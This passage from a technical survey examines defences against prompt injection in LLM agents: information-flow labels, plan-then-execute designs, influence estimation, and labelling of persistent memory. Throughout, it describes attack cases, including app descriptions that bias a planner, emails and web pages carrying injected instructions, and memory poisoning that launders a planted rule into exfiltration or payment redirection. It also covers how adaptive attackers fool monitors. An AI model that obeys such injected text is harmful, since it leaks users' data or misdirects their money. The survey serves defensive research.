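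*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem on IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each app in its own isolated environment. A user with two taxi apps, MetroHail and QuickRide, asks for the fare between two streets. QuickRide's description contains an instruction to leave MetroHail out of the plan. IsolateGPT's planner reads the description and leaves MetroHail out, so the user sees only QuickRide's fare. This happens during planning, before any app has run, so isolating the apps from each other doesn't prevent it.

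ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, after its three stages.

1. **Abstract plan.** From the user's request alone, a model invents the apps that it would like to have, each with a name, a description and types for its inputs and outputs. It then writes a program that uses them. To summarise a file, it might invent `DocumentLoader` and `TextSummarizer`.
2. **Concrete plan.** Another model matches each invented app to an installed one and writes code to translate between their inputs and outputs. The software then checks the plan against confidentiality labels. If several plans pass, it prefers one that needs fewer privileges.
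3. **Execution.** The software runs the plan, with each app in its own container. It treats an app's output as data of a declared type and never puts it into the planner's prompt.

The matching model compares each invented app with one installed app at a time. It doesn't see QuickRide's description when it evaluates MetroHail, so that description can't bias it against MetroHail. But it does read QuickRide's description when it evaluates QuickRide, so a dishonest app can still be chosen because of its own description and then return a false fare.

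This protection requires ACE's planner to work without a list of the available tools, which makes requests harder to complete. No InjecAgent attack succeeded against ACE, but its best combination of models, GPT-4o for planning and o3-mini for matching, completed only 75.2% of user requests. That combination matched the right app in 82.1% of cases, and some matched apps then failed to run. With GPT-4o in both roles, ACE completed 47.2% of requests.

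Each request in the benchmark needs one of the user's apps. At the best of these rates, a plan with five apps would work about 24% of the time if failures were independent. Newer models would probably match better, but the problem isn't unique to ACE. Girrens and Wang offer abstract planning as an option in SPA, and found that failed matches limited it more than their label checks did.

### Influence through a decision

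A program with an if-statement lets untrusted data act without being copied anywhere. Suppose a user writes, "If one of my emails says that Friday's team meeting is off, delete it from my calendar." The planner writes:

```
off = ask_reader("Is Friday's team meeting off?", emails)
if off:
    delete_event("Friday team meeting")
```

The event name comes from the user, so the argument is trusted. The planner also wrote the call before it had seen any email. A check on the argument's label would allow the deletion, even though any stranger can cause it by sending the right email. This is an implicit flow, in which the email influences what happens through the condition without any of its text reaching the tool.

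SPA tracks such influence with a program-counter label, written pc. It is a label on the current branch of the plan, and it starts as the label of the user's request. When the plan reaches a condition, the software computes a new label for everything inside the branches:

pc inside the branches = pc ⊔ label of the condition.

Each step then gets the join of the current pc and the labels of the data it uses, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ:

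label of the step = pc ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ.

In the example, `off` comes from strangers' emails, so it is labelled U (untrusted). The branch is labelled T ⊔ U = U, and the deletion is also labelled U, even though its argument is trusted. If the calendar tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan before any step runs.

An else-branch would get the same label, because the emails also determine whether it runs. Every step inside a loop gets the label of the loop's list, since anyone who can add items to the list can make those steps run more often. After the branch or loop, pc returns to its earlier value. This is safe because SPA discards any variable created inside, so these variables can't reveal to later steps which path the plan took.

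A planner that chooses its calls one at a time branches inside the model, when it reads a result and picks the next tool, so there is no if-statement to label. The label on its context acts as the pc instead, but the branch never ends, so the label covers every later call. A written program can confine a result's influence to the few steps that need it, which is an advantage in a long task.

If the software tracks implicit flows, however, the agent still can't do the meeting task, because the condition is untrusted and a calendar tool that requires trusted input rejects the plan. If the software ignores them, the agent can do the task, but strangers decide whether the event is created. That may be acceptable for a calendar entry but not for a payment. In both cases the user wrote the condition and so has arguably agreed to let an email determine the outcome, but labels alone can't record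 that agreement.

### When the plan turns out to be wrong

Conditions and loops help only with outcomes that the planner foresaw. Suppose an agent spends a week buying a printer and asks three suppliers for quotes. One replies that the printer is discontinued and recommends its successor, another wants a tax number before it will quote, and the third has moved its quote form to a new address. A fixed program would need a branch for each of these outcomes, written before the agent contacted any supplier.

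The number of possible routes through a plan can also double with each yes-or-no decision, so ten decisions can give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. A program can be much shorter than one that writes out every route separately if the branches rejoin, but the planner still has to get every combination right without seeing an intermediate result.

The obvious solution is to let the planner revise the plan as it learns more. The data it may read before a revision determines both how much it can adapt and how much an attacker can influence the plan.

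| When the planner may revise | What it reads first | What it can respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The user's request | Only outcomes it foresaw |
| Before any tool runs | The request and an account of the rule that the plan broke | Faults in the plan |
| After each step, from trusted results | The request and data from trusted sources | Trusted news, such as a colleague's budget figure |
| After each step, from all results | Everything the agent has found | Any outcome, including an attacker's instructions |

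SPA's planner gets one attempt per request. Girrens and Wang also withhold the reason for a rejection, since a planner that keeps revising an unsafe plan might eventually find a version that passes. CaMeLoT returns the reason, and strangers can't influence that feedback because no tool has run yet. This kind of repair can add a missing approval step to a plan, but it can't deal with a discontinued printer.

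Step-by-step planning from trusted results, as in f-secure, would help if the new information came from a colleague, but in the printer example it all comes from suppliers. Even error messages are untrusted, because they come from the supplier's website. If the planner receives only a notice that a step failed, it can try again or give up, but it can't detect that the form has moved.

If the planner reads the suppliers' replies, it can adapt to all three, but the replies are then in the context it uses to choose its next tool. Qu and colleagues state that planning without untrusted content severely restricts an agent whose decisions depend on outside data, and that relaxing the separation brings back the risk of following somebody else's instructions. With sound labels, the new plan would be untrusted, and a strict policy would block the order at the end of it. The agent then has one label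 for its whole context again, at least from that point on.

The dilemma is less severe when adapting the plan involves only harmless tools. An agent can replan its research any number of times if the tools available at that stage can't send private data or place orders. The dilemma becomes severe when untrusted findings determine a consequential action, which is often the last step of a long task.

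### Whether agents follow the plans they declare

All these designs assume that something makes the agent follow its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (September 2026) tested how agents perform without that enforcement, though they did not study security. They had a model write a plan, then passed the plan as text to an ordinary agent loop run by the same model. They used three open-weight models and four benchmarks, which cover simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repair (SWE-bench Verified).

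On ALFWorld and Mind2Web, the agents carried out all the declared steps in order in only 22% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. On ALFWorld, the models followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. A program checked whether each run matched its plan, and it agreed only modestly with two human annotators (κ = 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed with each other about as little (0.35), so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the decline with plan length is large.

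These agents often departed from their plans even though nobody was attacking them, so a plan that a model merely reads gives little protection. A monitor that treated every departure as a sign of injection would raise false alarms in most runs. The handoff from planner to executor is safe only if software controls the sequence of steps, as the executors in f-secure, CaMeL and ACE do.

Oota and colleagues also built executors that enforce a plan's structure. Two bear directly on the dilemma. One follows a fixed plan to the end, and the other revises the remaining plan after each step. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed, with the fixed plan first.

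| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.6 / 63.3 | 55.0 / 66.2 | 51.5 / 55.0 |
| Mind2Web | 4.8 / 5.3 | 3.6 / 3.2 | 14.7 / 11.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.2 / 39.5 | 30.3 / 23.9 | 24.7 / 17.0 |
| WebArena | 37.2 / 38.9 | 36.4 / 31.5 | 29.0 / 36.4 |

Replanning helped all three models on ALFWorld, probably because an agent looking for an object can't know in advance where it will be. On the other benchmarks it helped in four of nine cases and hurt in five. Replanning therefore helps less than the printer example suggests, at least for models of this size, which may revise a good plan into a worse one. But these fixed plans were less restrictive than CaMeL's, because the same model wrote the plan and carried it out, with no barrier between it and the data. A planner that can't see any of the data probably loses more than these figures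 show.

Enforced structure mattered most on long tasks. On ALFWorld, the ordinary agent loop got much worse as tasks grew longer, with or without a plan in its context. Two other executors held up better. One splits the task into subgoals for separate workers and combines their results. The other carries out several candidate plans and keeps the best outcome.

Neither transfers directly to a secure agent. A coordinator that reads its workers' reports also reads any untrusted text in them, and an agent can't try three plans that each end in a payment and keep the best one. Subgoals are more promising, because a planner could set them from the user's request alone and leave the details to workers with few permissions.

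### Text that sways a judgement

Separation keeps strangers' text away from the model that acts, but the model that reads it still has to form a view of it, and some attacks target that view. Wu and colleagues give the example of a web page containing an instruction not to summarise any web page, so that the quarantined model refuses to do its job. A filter might recognise that instruction, but the self-praise in Qu and colleagues' example of a submitted paper contains no instruction to recognise.

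Qu and colleagues call the missing property "judgment integrity" and define it as follows. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on request q after reading data d, such as a score or a ranking. Let δ be an addition that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it wouldn't change the answer of a correct reasoner. The agent has judgment integrity if, for every such δ,

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where d ⊕ δ is the data with the addition. Boasting doesn't change what a paper contributes, so it shouldn't change the score.

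The definition states the goal clearly but is hard to apply, because somebody has to decide what is irrelevant. Praise from experts is irrelevant to a reviewer checking whether a proof is correct, but it may be fair evidence for a shopper choosing a printer. The shopper also needs a way to check whether the praise is invented, which no label provides. Qu and colleagues wrote a position paper and didn't measure how often such text succeeds.

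They rate CaMeL as fully enforcing the integrity of instructions and data flows, but as offering no protection for judgement. The same limit applies to every design that separates planning from reading. These designs protect a decision by keeping untrusted text away from it, but a model has to read a text to review or rank it.

Labels can still limit the consequences. A ranking of printers based on web reviews is labelled U, and a purchase that depends on it inherits that label through either the product's name or the branch that selected it. A policy that requires trusted input will block the purchase until somebody accepts the choice. But if the user told the agent to buy whichever printer has the best reviews, and the policy allows it, reviewers can determine which printer the agent buys.

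An omission is harder to contain. If misleading text leads the reading model to drop a supplier from the shortlist on Monday, that supplier will be missing from everything the agent does for the rest of the week. The labels on the remaining names won't reveal the omission, even if they are all correct.

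## Estimating which inputs influenced an output

Suppose an agent's context window holds ten messages, nine from the user's colleagues and one from a stranger, and the model writes "The meeting is in room 4." Perhaps one colleague mentioned the room and the other nine messages made no difference. The line doesn't show which messages influenced it, because the model processed all ten together. To be sound, a tracker has to treat all ten as influences, so the line gets the join of their labels, which is untrusted because of the stranger's message.

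Hiding the stranger's message would have avoided this, but the software often can't tell in advance what the planner will need. Several designs instead estimate which inputs an output depends on. If the line about the room depended only on the colleague's message, it could carry that message's label, but the estimate may be wrong.

### Finding a set of inputs that suffices

In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) test whether the model could have written much the same output from less restricted inputs, without trying to look inside it. Let x be the prompt, C the set of messages in the context, and L the join of those messages' labels. Their method, permissive propagation, works as follows.

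1. The software runs the model on all of C and gets an output y.
2. It takes a less restrictive label L′ and collects the messages whose labels are at or below L′. Call this subset C′. If the only labels are T (trusted) and U (untrusted), C′ is simply the trusted messages.
3. It checks how well the model predicts y from C′ alone. The measure is perplexity (PP), which is low when the model finds a text unsurprising. The software accepts L′ if PP(y | x, C′) − PP(y | x, C) ≤ λ, where λ is a tolerance that the designer sets.
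4. If L′ passes, the software tries the labels below it. If L′ fails, it abandons that branch of the search.
5. It chooses one of the labels that passed, runs the model again on that label's subset, and returns the new output y′ with the new label. It throws y away.

In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City. The search returns a reliable source that gives 8.4 million and an unreliable one that gives about 8 million. The reliable source is enough to answer the question, so the software runs the model again without the unreliable one and labels the new answer as trusted.

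The method is sound because of its last step. An attacker who wrote one of the messages can distort the estimate in step 3, but the model that writes y′ never reads that message if its label is above L′. A wrong estimate can therefore make y′ less useful, but can't put the attacker's text into y′. If the software skipped the second run and attached the better label to y, any influence the estimate had missed would look trusted.

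A small influence remains, because the untrusted messages affect whether y′ replaces y. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can therefore add distracting text to stop the label from improving. The same influence can leak secrets, because whether an answer is labeled public or secret depends partly on the secret documents. Each label may reveal up to one bit about them, and an always-on agent may produce thousands of labeled answers.

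If the designer already knows that an output must be trusted, the search is unnecessary because the software can give the model only trusted messages from the start. Siddiqui and colleagues see more benefit when nobody yet knows how an output will be used, as with an email that someone may later forward.

### How often the labels improve

They tested the method with two sizes of Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, on three datasets that they built.

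| Dataset | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented personal records | 64 questions, each with 14 documents that all have different labels | Exactly the right labels for 86% of questions |
| News | 3,465 questions about 240 pairs of reliable and unreliable articles | Exactly the right label for 73% to 75% |
| Agent conversations | 40 conversations, 20 of which allow a better label | A better label in 17 of the 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger |

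Siddiqui and colleagues report, in summary, that the labels were exact in at least 75% of cases. For the news articles, the figure reaches 75% only with rounding, and only if the software retrieves every relevant article. With an ordinary search tool, it was about 64%.

In the news results, a better label was possible for only 647 of the 3,465 questions (19%), because the rest needed the unreliable article or had no restrictive label to remove. The smaller model found the better label for 57% of the 647 and the larger one for 39%. In about a fifth of the cases where the method relaxed a label, it dropped an article that the answer needed. The label on the new answer was still correct, but the answer could change.

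Asking the model which documents it used takes much less compute. On the personal records, this produced the right labels for 2% of questions with the smaller model and 13% with the larger. It worked better on the agent conversations, which had only two documents to choose from. Of the labels there that could be improved, it improved 45% with the smaller model and 80% with the larger.

### Screening the history before each tool call

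*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the agent loop but makes the estimate first. It divides the history into labelled regions, which can be whole messages or parts of them, such as the body of an email. Before each step, the software does the following.

1. A screener picks out the regions that the next step needs.
2. The software joins the labels of those regions. Call the result ℓ.
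3. It blanks out every region whose label isn't at or below ℓ.
4. The model reads the redacted history and proposes a tool call.
5. The software compares ℓ with the tool's policy. If the policy doesn't allow the call, it asks the user.
6. When the tool returns a result, the software joins ℓ to the result's own label.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a separate language model that reads the history, with numbered markers around each region, and lists the relevant regions. The other uses attention, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. The agent writes a draft, a small open-weight model estimates how much each region contributed to it, and a small neural network turns those scores into a yes or no for each region. They trained this network on 40 AgentDojo cases, and it was right about 81% of the time on the cases they held back.

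In RTBAS, the screener's mistakes make the agent less useful, but they don't put a trusted label on anything influenced by a stranger's email. If the screener wrongly leaves out the email, the software blanks it and the model has to work without it. If the screener wrongly includes the email, the user gets an unnecessary question. RTBAS can therefore use a screener with 81% accuracy, which would be useless in a filter that had to catch attacks.

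Because the software redacts by label, one relevant untrusted email lets the model see every other untrusted email, including any that contain an attack. With only two integrity labels, RTBAS in effect chooses between the full context and the trusted part of it. It makes this choice again at every step, which still improves on keeping one running label for the whole history, because that label can never become trusted again once it is untrusted. With RTBAS, an agent can read a web page in its third step and make a trusted payment in its fourth, provided the payment doesn't depend on the page.

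In the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, nobody was available to answer questions, so RTBAS skipped every call the policy didn't allow. Without attacks, utility fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. Under attack, it fell by less than 1% with the first and 3% with the second, probably because attacks also stop an undefended agent from finishing its work. RTBAS blocked every attack that violated its policies. One attack got through without violating them because the injected text was in a field labelled as the user's own writing.

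The average combines very different results across settings. RTBAS did slightly better than the undefended agent on travel and workspace tasks, but it completed only 33% of Slack tasks with the attention screener and 22% with the language-model screener. Many Slack tasks require the agent to read a web page and act on it. The action then depends on untrusted text, so even a perfect screener would have to keep the restrictive label.

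Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks involving private data, such as booking a flight with a stored credit card. Asking the user before every call led to unnecessary questions in 11 tasks. The language-model screener reduced this to 3 and the attention screener to 6. Each screener withheld private data without asking the user in 4 tasks that needed it. A defence that always redacted private data withheld needed data in 19 tasks.

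Both screeners roughly doubled the time and cost of AgentDojo's banking tasks. Zhong and colleagues argue that permissive propagation adds far more overhead, with 16 to 64 extra model calls for a set of four to six labels. That can happen when many labels have no order between them. If all the labels can be ranked, the search goes down the list and stops at the first failure, so a system with only trusted and untrusted labels needs one comparison.

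### Letting the estimate decide whether a call runs

Two designs from 2026 detect attacks by estimating which inputs influenced an output, without keeping all untrusted text away from the model. This makes the agent more useful because it can still act on what a stranger wrote, but errors in the estimates now affect security.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the agent before each tool call. The rerun keeps the same history but rewrites outside content so that it still informs the model but has less power to direct it. If the user's request was driving the call, a similar call should appear in the rerun. If an injected instruction was driving it, the call should disappear or change substantially, and the software then blocks the original call. The comparison allows for small differences, since a model may word the same call in different ways.

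He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on four models and two benchmarks, and no standard attack succeeded. Utility fell by about 3%, and the agent used about twice as many tokens. They then gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence, a view of the agent's inputs and outputs, and many attempts. With Gemini 2.5 as the agent's model, 6.6% of these attacks succeeded. Other defences that had done well against standard attacks let through between 29.5% and 82.0%. They state that AttriGuard is not provably robust, and they exclude cases where the user hands a decision over to outside text entirely, such as "complete the to-do list in this file".

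Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, calculate a score for each input instead. When the agent proposes a sensitive call Y, a smaller model estimates the probability of Y with and without each input X:

Δ(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / length of Y.

A high score means that the call becomes much less likely when X is missing. The software flags an untrusted input S if

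Δ(S) > Δ(user's request) − τ.

With τ = 0, it flags any input that contributed more to the call than the user's own request did. A larger τ makes it flag more inputs. When it flags an input, another model rewrites that input to remove instructions, the software deletes the agent's reasoning from that point on, and the agent chooses again. Unlike permissive propagation, this method keeps the untrusted text in edited form for the second attempt.

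Removing one input at a time can underestimate influence. If an attacker puts the same instruction in two emails, deleting either one leaves the other, so both may score close to zero even though together they determined the call. A generous τ may catch them but will also flag more harmless inputs. Permissive propagation and RTBAS avoid this problem because they remove everything above a given label at once.

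Kim, Parmar and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that any malicious call runs in an episode of n steps. If m is the number of malicious calls available, the probability is at most

n × m × e^−(β + γ).

Here β measures how strongly the agent prefers the correct call when it sees no untrusted text, and γ measures how much less the cleaned text supports a malicious call than the correct one. The proof assumes that both are positive, which means assuming that the cleaning works. The bound weakens as the agent takes more steps. If β + γ were 10 and there were one malicious call, the bound would be 0.5% for 100 steps but 45% for 10,000.

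### Graded labels

CausalArmor's scores are matters of degree, but it uses each score once and then discards it. A label could carry such a number along with the data. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe the precise tracking of labels through a language model as an open challenge. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three lines of research:

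- graded labels, which record how much information an output carries about each labelled input;
- experiments that remove or change an input and measure the effect on the agent's actions;
- studies of the model's internal workings that produce a simpler algorithm through which ordinary labels could pass.

A graded label might record that the user's notes strongly influenced a draft and a web page barely influenced it. A policy could then allow the agent to send the draft, while a label of U would block it.

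Amounts of information are harder to manage than ordinary labels because they add up. Joining U with U always gives U, but if each message reveals at most a tenth of a bit about a secret, 100 messages can reveal ten bits, enough to identify one employee among 1,000. A long-running agent would need a running total for each secret as well as a limit for each message.

A small amount of influence can also be decisive. In a 200-word payment request, an attacker who supplies only the account number determines who gets the money. A graded label on the whole request would make the attacker's contribution look negligible, so the software would have to measure influence on each argument separately.

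Estimating influence also requires deciding what counts as one input, which the same paper calls the problem of labelling granularity. It suggests dividing the text at message boundaries or, for an agent that browses the web, giving the text from each website its own label. Smaller units allow more precise estimates but require more measurements.

### Reconstructing influence afterwards

These estimates can also help show what happened during a run after the agent has finished. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which searches the records of an agent's run for paths from sources, such as web searches, to sinks, such as tools that send email. It distinguishes three kinds of propagation.

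| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit content | The source's content reaches the sink, perhaps in other words | A report paraphrases a confidential patient note |
| Implicit control | The source changes which call the agent makes or whether it makes one | A search result tells the agent to upload its findings before running any code |
| Asynchronous reuse | The content passes through storage and returns in a later session | An agent saves a financial forecast and uses it days later |

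While the agent runs, the software records where content came from and attaches a unique code to each source's text. During the audit, it checks each call to a sink, first for the code, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, and then for similar meaning in short passages of a long document. If it finds nothing, it gives another language model two versions of the history, one with the source replaced by neutral text, and uses that model to predict whether the agent would still have made the call. AttriGuard reruns the agent instead of relying on a prediction.

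Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Every scenario contains a source and a sink, but information flows between them in only half. The table compares NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES, using GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. F1 combines the share of alarms that were right and the share of flows found into one score between 0 and 1. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

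| Detector | Flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES-style baseline | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |
| Flagging every scenario | 200 | 200 | 0.667 |

The baseline does worse than flagging everything, so it is a poor stand-in for sound tracking, which should find nearly all the flows and raise many false alarms. It raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. This suggests it failed to connect properly to those frameworks' tools. NeuroTaint's score is impressive, but we can infer little about FIDES as a defence from the gap between its score and the baseline's.

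NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output merely covered the same topic as the source, but only 1 of the 140 ordinary scenarios with no flow. Most of the flows it missed had gone through several rounds of paraphrase. It found 37 of the 40 implicit flows, which can't be detected by looking for copied text.

The share of flows that NeuroTaint found fell to 55% when the agent was Claude Opus 4.6. This is partly because a stronger model ignores some of the injected text, but TaintBench still counts those scenarios as containing a flow. The figure therefore doesn't show how many real flows NeuroTaint would miss in a stronger agent.

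After an agent sends a payment, an audit can show which web page led to it. This helps the user undo related damage and correct the policy that allowed the payment, although the audit can't recover the money. False alarms are also less disruptive than in a system that blocks calls, because they take up a reviewer's time instead of stopping the user's work. The reviewer can be another model. When Opus 4.6 reviewed NeuroTaint's 203 alarms for unsafe actions, it dismissed all 16 false ones and upheld 179 of the 187 real ones.

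The review is needed because influence alone doesn't make an action wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, distinguishes evidence that supports a decision from anything that merely influenced it. A genuine invoice and a fraudulent one can influence a payment in the same way, but only the genuine one justifies it. Wang and colleagues also found that few systems report any protection against changes to their records. Without such protection, a hijacked agent that can run commands might edit the log an auditor would rely on.

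### When the attacker writes the evidence

Every estimate of influence relies on text that an attacker may have written to distort the estimate. Christodorescu et al. argue, much as Willison did about filters, that a patient attacker will find the 1% of cases that a 99% reliable monitor gets wrong. They consider it challenging and "perhaps impossible" to build provable defences from such components. He et al. add that asking an agent to explain its own actions is unsafe, because a hijacked model can invent an innocent reason.

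Defenders of estimates reply, with good evidence, that sound tracking blocks too much to be useful. When Li and colleagues used only PACE's check for paths from untrusted data, their agent completed 13.6% of its tasks, compared with 76.8% without any checks. Users may switch off a defence that stops them from getting their work done, or approve every call without reading it if they have to confirm each one.

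The objection is much stronger against some designs than others. AttriGuard and CausalArmor let a call go ahead when the estimate shows nothing suspicious, so an attack that fools the estimate succeeds. The 6.6% attack success rate against AttriGuard is low for an attacker with so much information, but too high for AttriGuard to be a bank account's only protection. In permissive propagation and RTBAS, the estimate only determines what the model may read, and the label follows from what it did read, so these designs are better for payments and other irreversible actions. They remove only unnecessary labels, though, so they can't help with tasks like those in the Slack tests.

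A correct label doesn't guarantee the right action if the screener removes something important. Suppose a user writes, "Pay Acme on Friday unless they email to cancel the order", and Acme emails to cancel. If RTBAS's screener marks the email as irrelevant, the software blanks it, and the model may make the payment. The policy allows the call because everything the model read was trusted. If the screener had kept the email, its restrictive label would have made the software ask the user first.

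## Labels on memory that outlasts a request or session

The screeners and reruns described so far need the agent's history, with each message still separate and labelled. A long-running agent loses that history when its context window fills up, or when it stops and later restarts with an empty one, and it has to reload whatever it still needs. If the text is reloaded without its label, the software can't tell a stranger's words from the agent's own.

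### How data outlives its context

Many agents have memory tools. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested agents in which the model calls one tool to save a fact and another to recall it. The facts stay in a database when the software wipes the conversation between sessions. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its memory in text files. Agents also write plans and drafts to ordinary files and read them again the next day.

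Summaries carry data forward within a single job. When the context window is nearly full, the software has the model summarise the older messages and then deletes them, which developers call compaction. Under the join rule, the summary gets the combined label of everything in the model's context when it wrote the summary. If one of the 200 messages it replaces was a stranger's email, the summary is untrusted, even if it doesn't mention the email.

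Compaction also destroys detail that finer tracking needs. Before compaction, software like RTBAS could blank out the email and keep the other 199 messages. Afterwards, the history is one untrusted block of text, and nobody can remove the email's influence from it. The software could avoid this by having a model summarise the trusted messages separately and storing a summary of the rest as a variable. This is less of a problem for a FIDES planner, because the values it hides never enter its history, so a summary of that history is still trusted. But the summary has to keep the variable names, and the software has to keep the values and labels they refer to.

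### A summary in the agent's own words

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives an example of what happens when the label is lost. An agent researching a task reads a web page that contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent paraphrases the page and saves the result as a note. Several weeks later, the user mentions backups during another job, and the agent finds the note and sends the list. To a filter, the note looks like an ordinary reminder in the agent's usual style.

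*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure across several agents. Someone hides an instruction in a comment on a proposed code change. The reviewing agent summarises the discussion and archives the summary. Another agent later retrieves the summary as trusted background and releases malicious code because of it.

Louck calls this laundering, and lists two other ways to do it. A trusted tool may return text that an attacker supplied, so that the text seems to come from the tool. An attacker can also plant the same false claim in several places, so that the copies appear to confirm each other. Louck built a formal model of agent memory, with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and used a program to check every state the model could reach. When permission to act depended on an item's content, or on a link to its source that paraphrasing can break, the program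 found a three-step attack in which the agent saves untrusted text, paraphrases it and then acts on it.

An agent can lose labels without an attack, because trackers often hold them in the running program's memory. When the program stops, the labels disappear but the database keeps the text. NeuroTaint, the auditing tool by Cai and colleagues, avoids this by writing the labels into a metadata field next to each stored value. It also saves its graph of sources and tool calls at the end of a session and reloads it at the start of the next. Retrieving a stored value restores its label but raises no alarm. NeuroTaint runs its audit later, when the agent calls a sensitive tool, such as one that sends email.

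A plain text file has no metadata field of this kind. The agent could write "source: web" at the top of a note, but a later rewrite may drop the line, and an attacker could write "source: user" instead. The software therefore has to store the label where the model can't edit it.

### How often a planted rule takes effect later

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how far injected rules carry over between sessions, using 288 test cases with two phases each.

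1. **Exposure.** The agent does a task that involves a file or message containing the attacker's rule. The researchers then check whether the agent has saved the rule to its memory.
2. **Trigger.** They delete the source and start a new session with the agent's memory intact. The user asks for something ordinary, and the request mentions neither the rule nor the value that the attacker wants.

In one case, an expense record names Northstar Travel as the company to reimburse. An imported note tells the agent to use Harbor Clearing in future summaries. After the note is gone, the user asks for a routine summary. The attack succeeds if the agent names Harbor Clearing.

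The tests used two agents, OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Code, each with two models from 2025. The table covers the 192 cases in which the rule came from outside content, each run three times.

| Agent and model | Attempts | Agent saved the rule | Agent later followed it | Share of saved rules | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 576 | 480 | 360 | 75.0% | 62.5% |
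| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 576 | 432 | 330 | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 576 | 528 | 330 | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 576 | 480 | 285 | 59.4% | 49.5% |

Wang and colleagues report that the share of saved rules ranges from 59% to 76%. The last column is one of their counts divided by another. In about 56% of the trigger sessions, averaged over the four configurations, the agent followed the attacker's rule, completed the user's task and showed no odd behaviour. A user who reads such a summary has little reason to suspect it.

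The exposure phase makes saving more likely than usual, because the user asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention and the agent gets a second prompt if it doesn't save the rule the first time. The high saving rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would save a stranger's rule unasked. A separate test with a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave the agent only one exposure. A seller's image on a web page contained an instruction to remember to rank that seller's product first. The agent saved the rule in 52.5% of cases and put the product first in a later session in 40.0%, compared with 2.5% after a clean image.

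In another test with Claude Code, putting four unrelated sessions between exposure and trigger made little difference. The share of all cases in which the agent followed the rule fell from 35% to 30% with GPT-5 and from 25% to 20% with Gemini.

Leong's experiment shows why one harmless-looking session is little evidence that an agent's memory is safe. In the first session, the agent saved a fake compliance rule about forwarding email to an outside address. After two ordinary sessions, the user asked for a draft of a status email, and GPT-5.4 sent nothing to the attacker in any of 40 runs. With the same rule in memory and only the request changed, so that the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email, it sent a copy to the attacker in all 20 runs.

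Leong also tried removing the tool that recalls stored facts, which stopped the attack on eight of nine open-weight models. In a further test, three models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI got around the removal by finding the original document again in the company's document collection, and between 32.5% and 97.5% of the attacks on them succeeded. Labelling only the memory item has the same weakness, so the source needs the label too, because the agent can reread it.

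### One label per session or one per item

Suppose the software does save labels. It still has to decide what each one covers, and Zou and colleagues argue for labelling items over sessions. Their AgentKernel is a proposed security layer between an agent and its models, tools and storage. In their example, one session contains three pieces of data:

- a user preference, labelled (T, L);
- a private email, labelled (T, H);
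- an excerpt from a web page, labelled (U, L).

If everything the agent saves from the session gets the session's label, all of it becomes

(T, L) ⊔ (T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H).

The user's preference is now labeled untrusted and secret, although it was neither when the user stated it. The rule is sound because every item's label covers all of its sources, but it makes most of the agent's memory unusable for anything important.

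In longer sessions, a session-level rule is more likely to mark memory items untrusted even when they came from trusted data. For a rough estimate, suppose each step has an independent 5% chance of reading untrusted data, as in the earlier example, and produces one memory item based on that step alone. After 50 steps, the rule would mark every item untrusted in 92% of sessions, although on average only 5% of items would come from untrusted data.

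AgentKernel labels each item separately, in five steps.

1. It divides the conversation into segments with known sources.
2. It extracts candidate memory items.
3. For each item, it works out which segments support it.
4. It searches for the least restrictive label whose segments still support the item, allowing a small loss of quality.
5. It returns all the labels that are minimal in this sense, since there may be more than one.

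Step 5 matters when two sources independently support the same fact. If a private email and a public web page both give the date of a conference, the date can be labeled (T, H) based on the email or (U, L) based on the page. Neither label is below the other. The first would let the agent book a flight, and the second would let it mention the date in public.

The search in step 4 resembles permissive propagation and also uses a tolerance λ. But permissive propagation was sound because the model rewrote its answer using only the permitted messages. AgentKernel's five steps don't include rewriting the item. So if the model had read the web page when it worded the item, the page may have influenced the wording, even though the email would have been enough to support the item.

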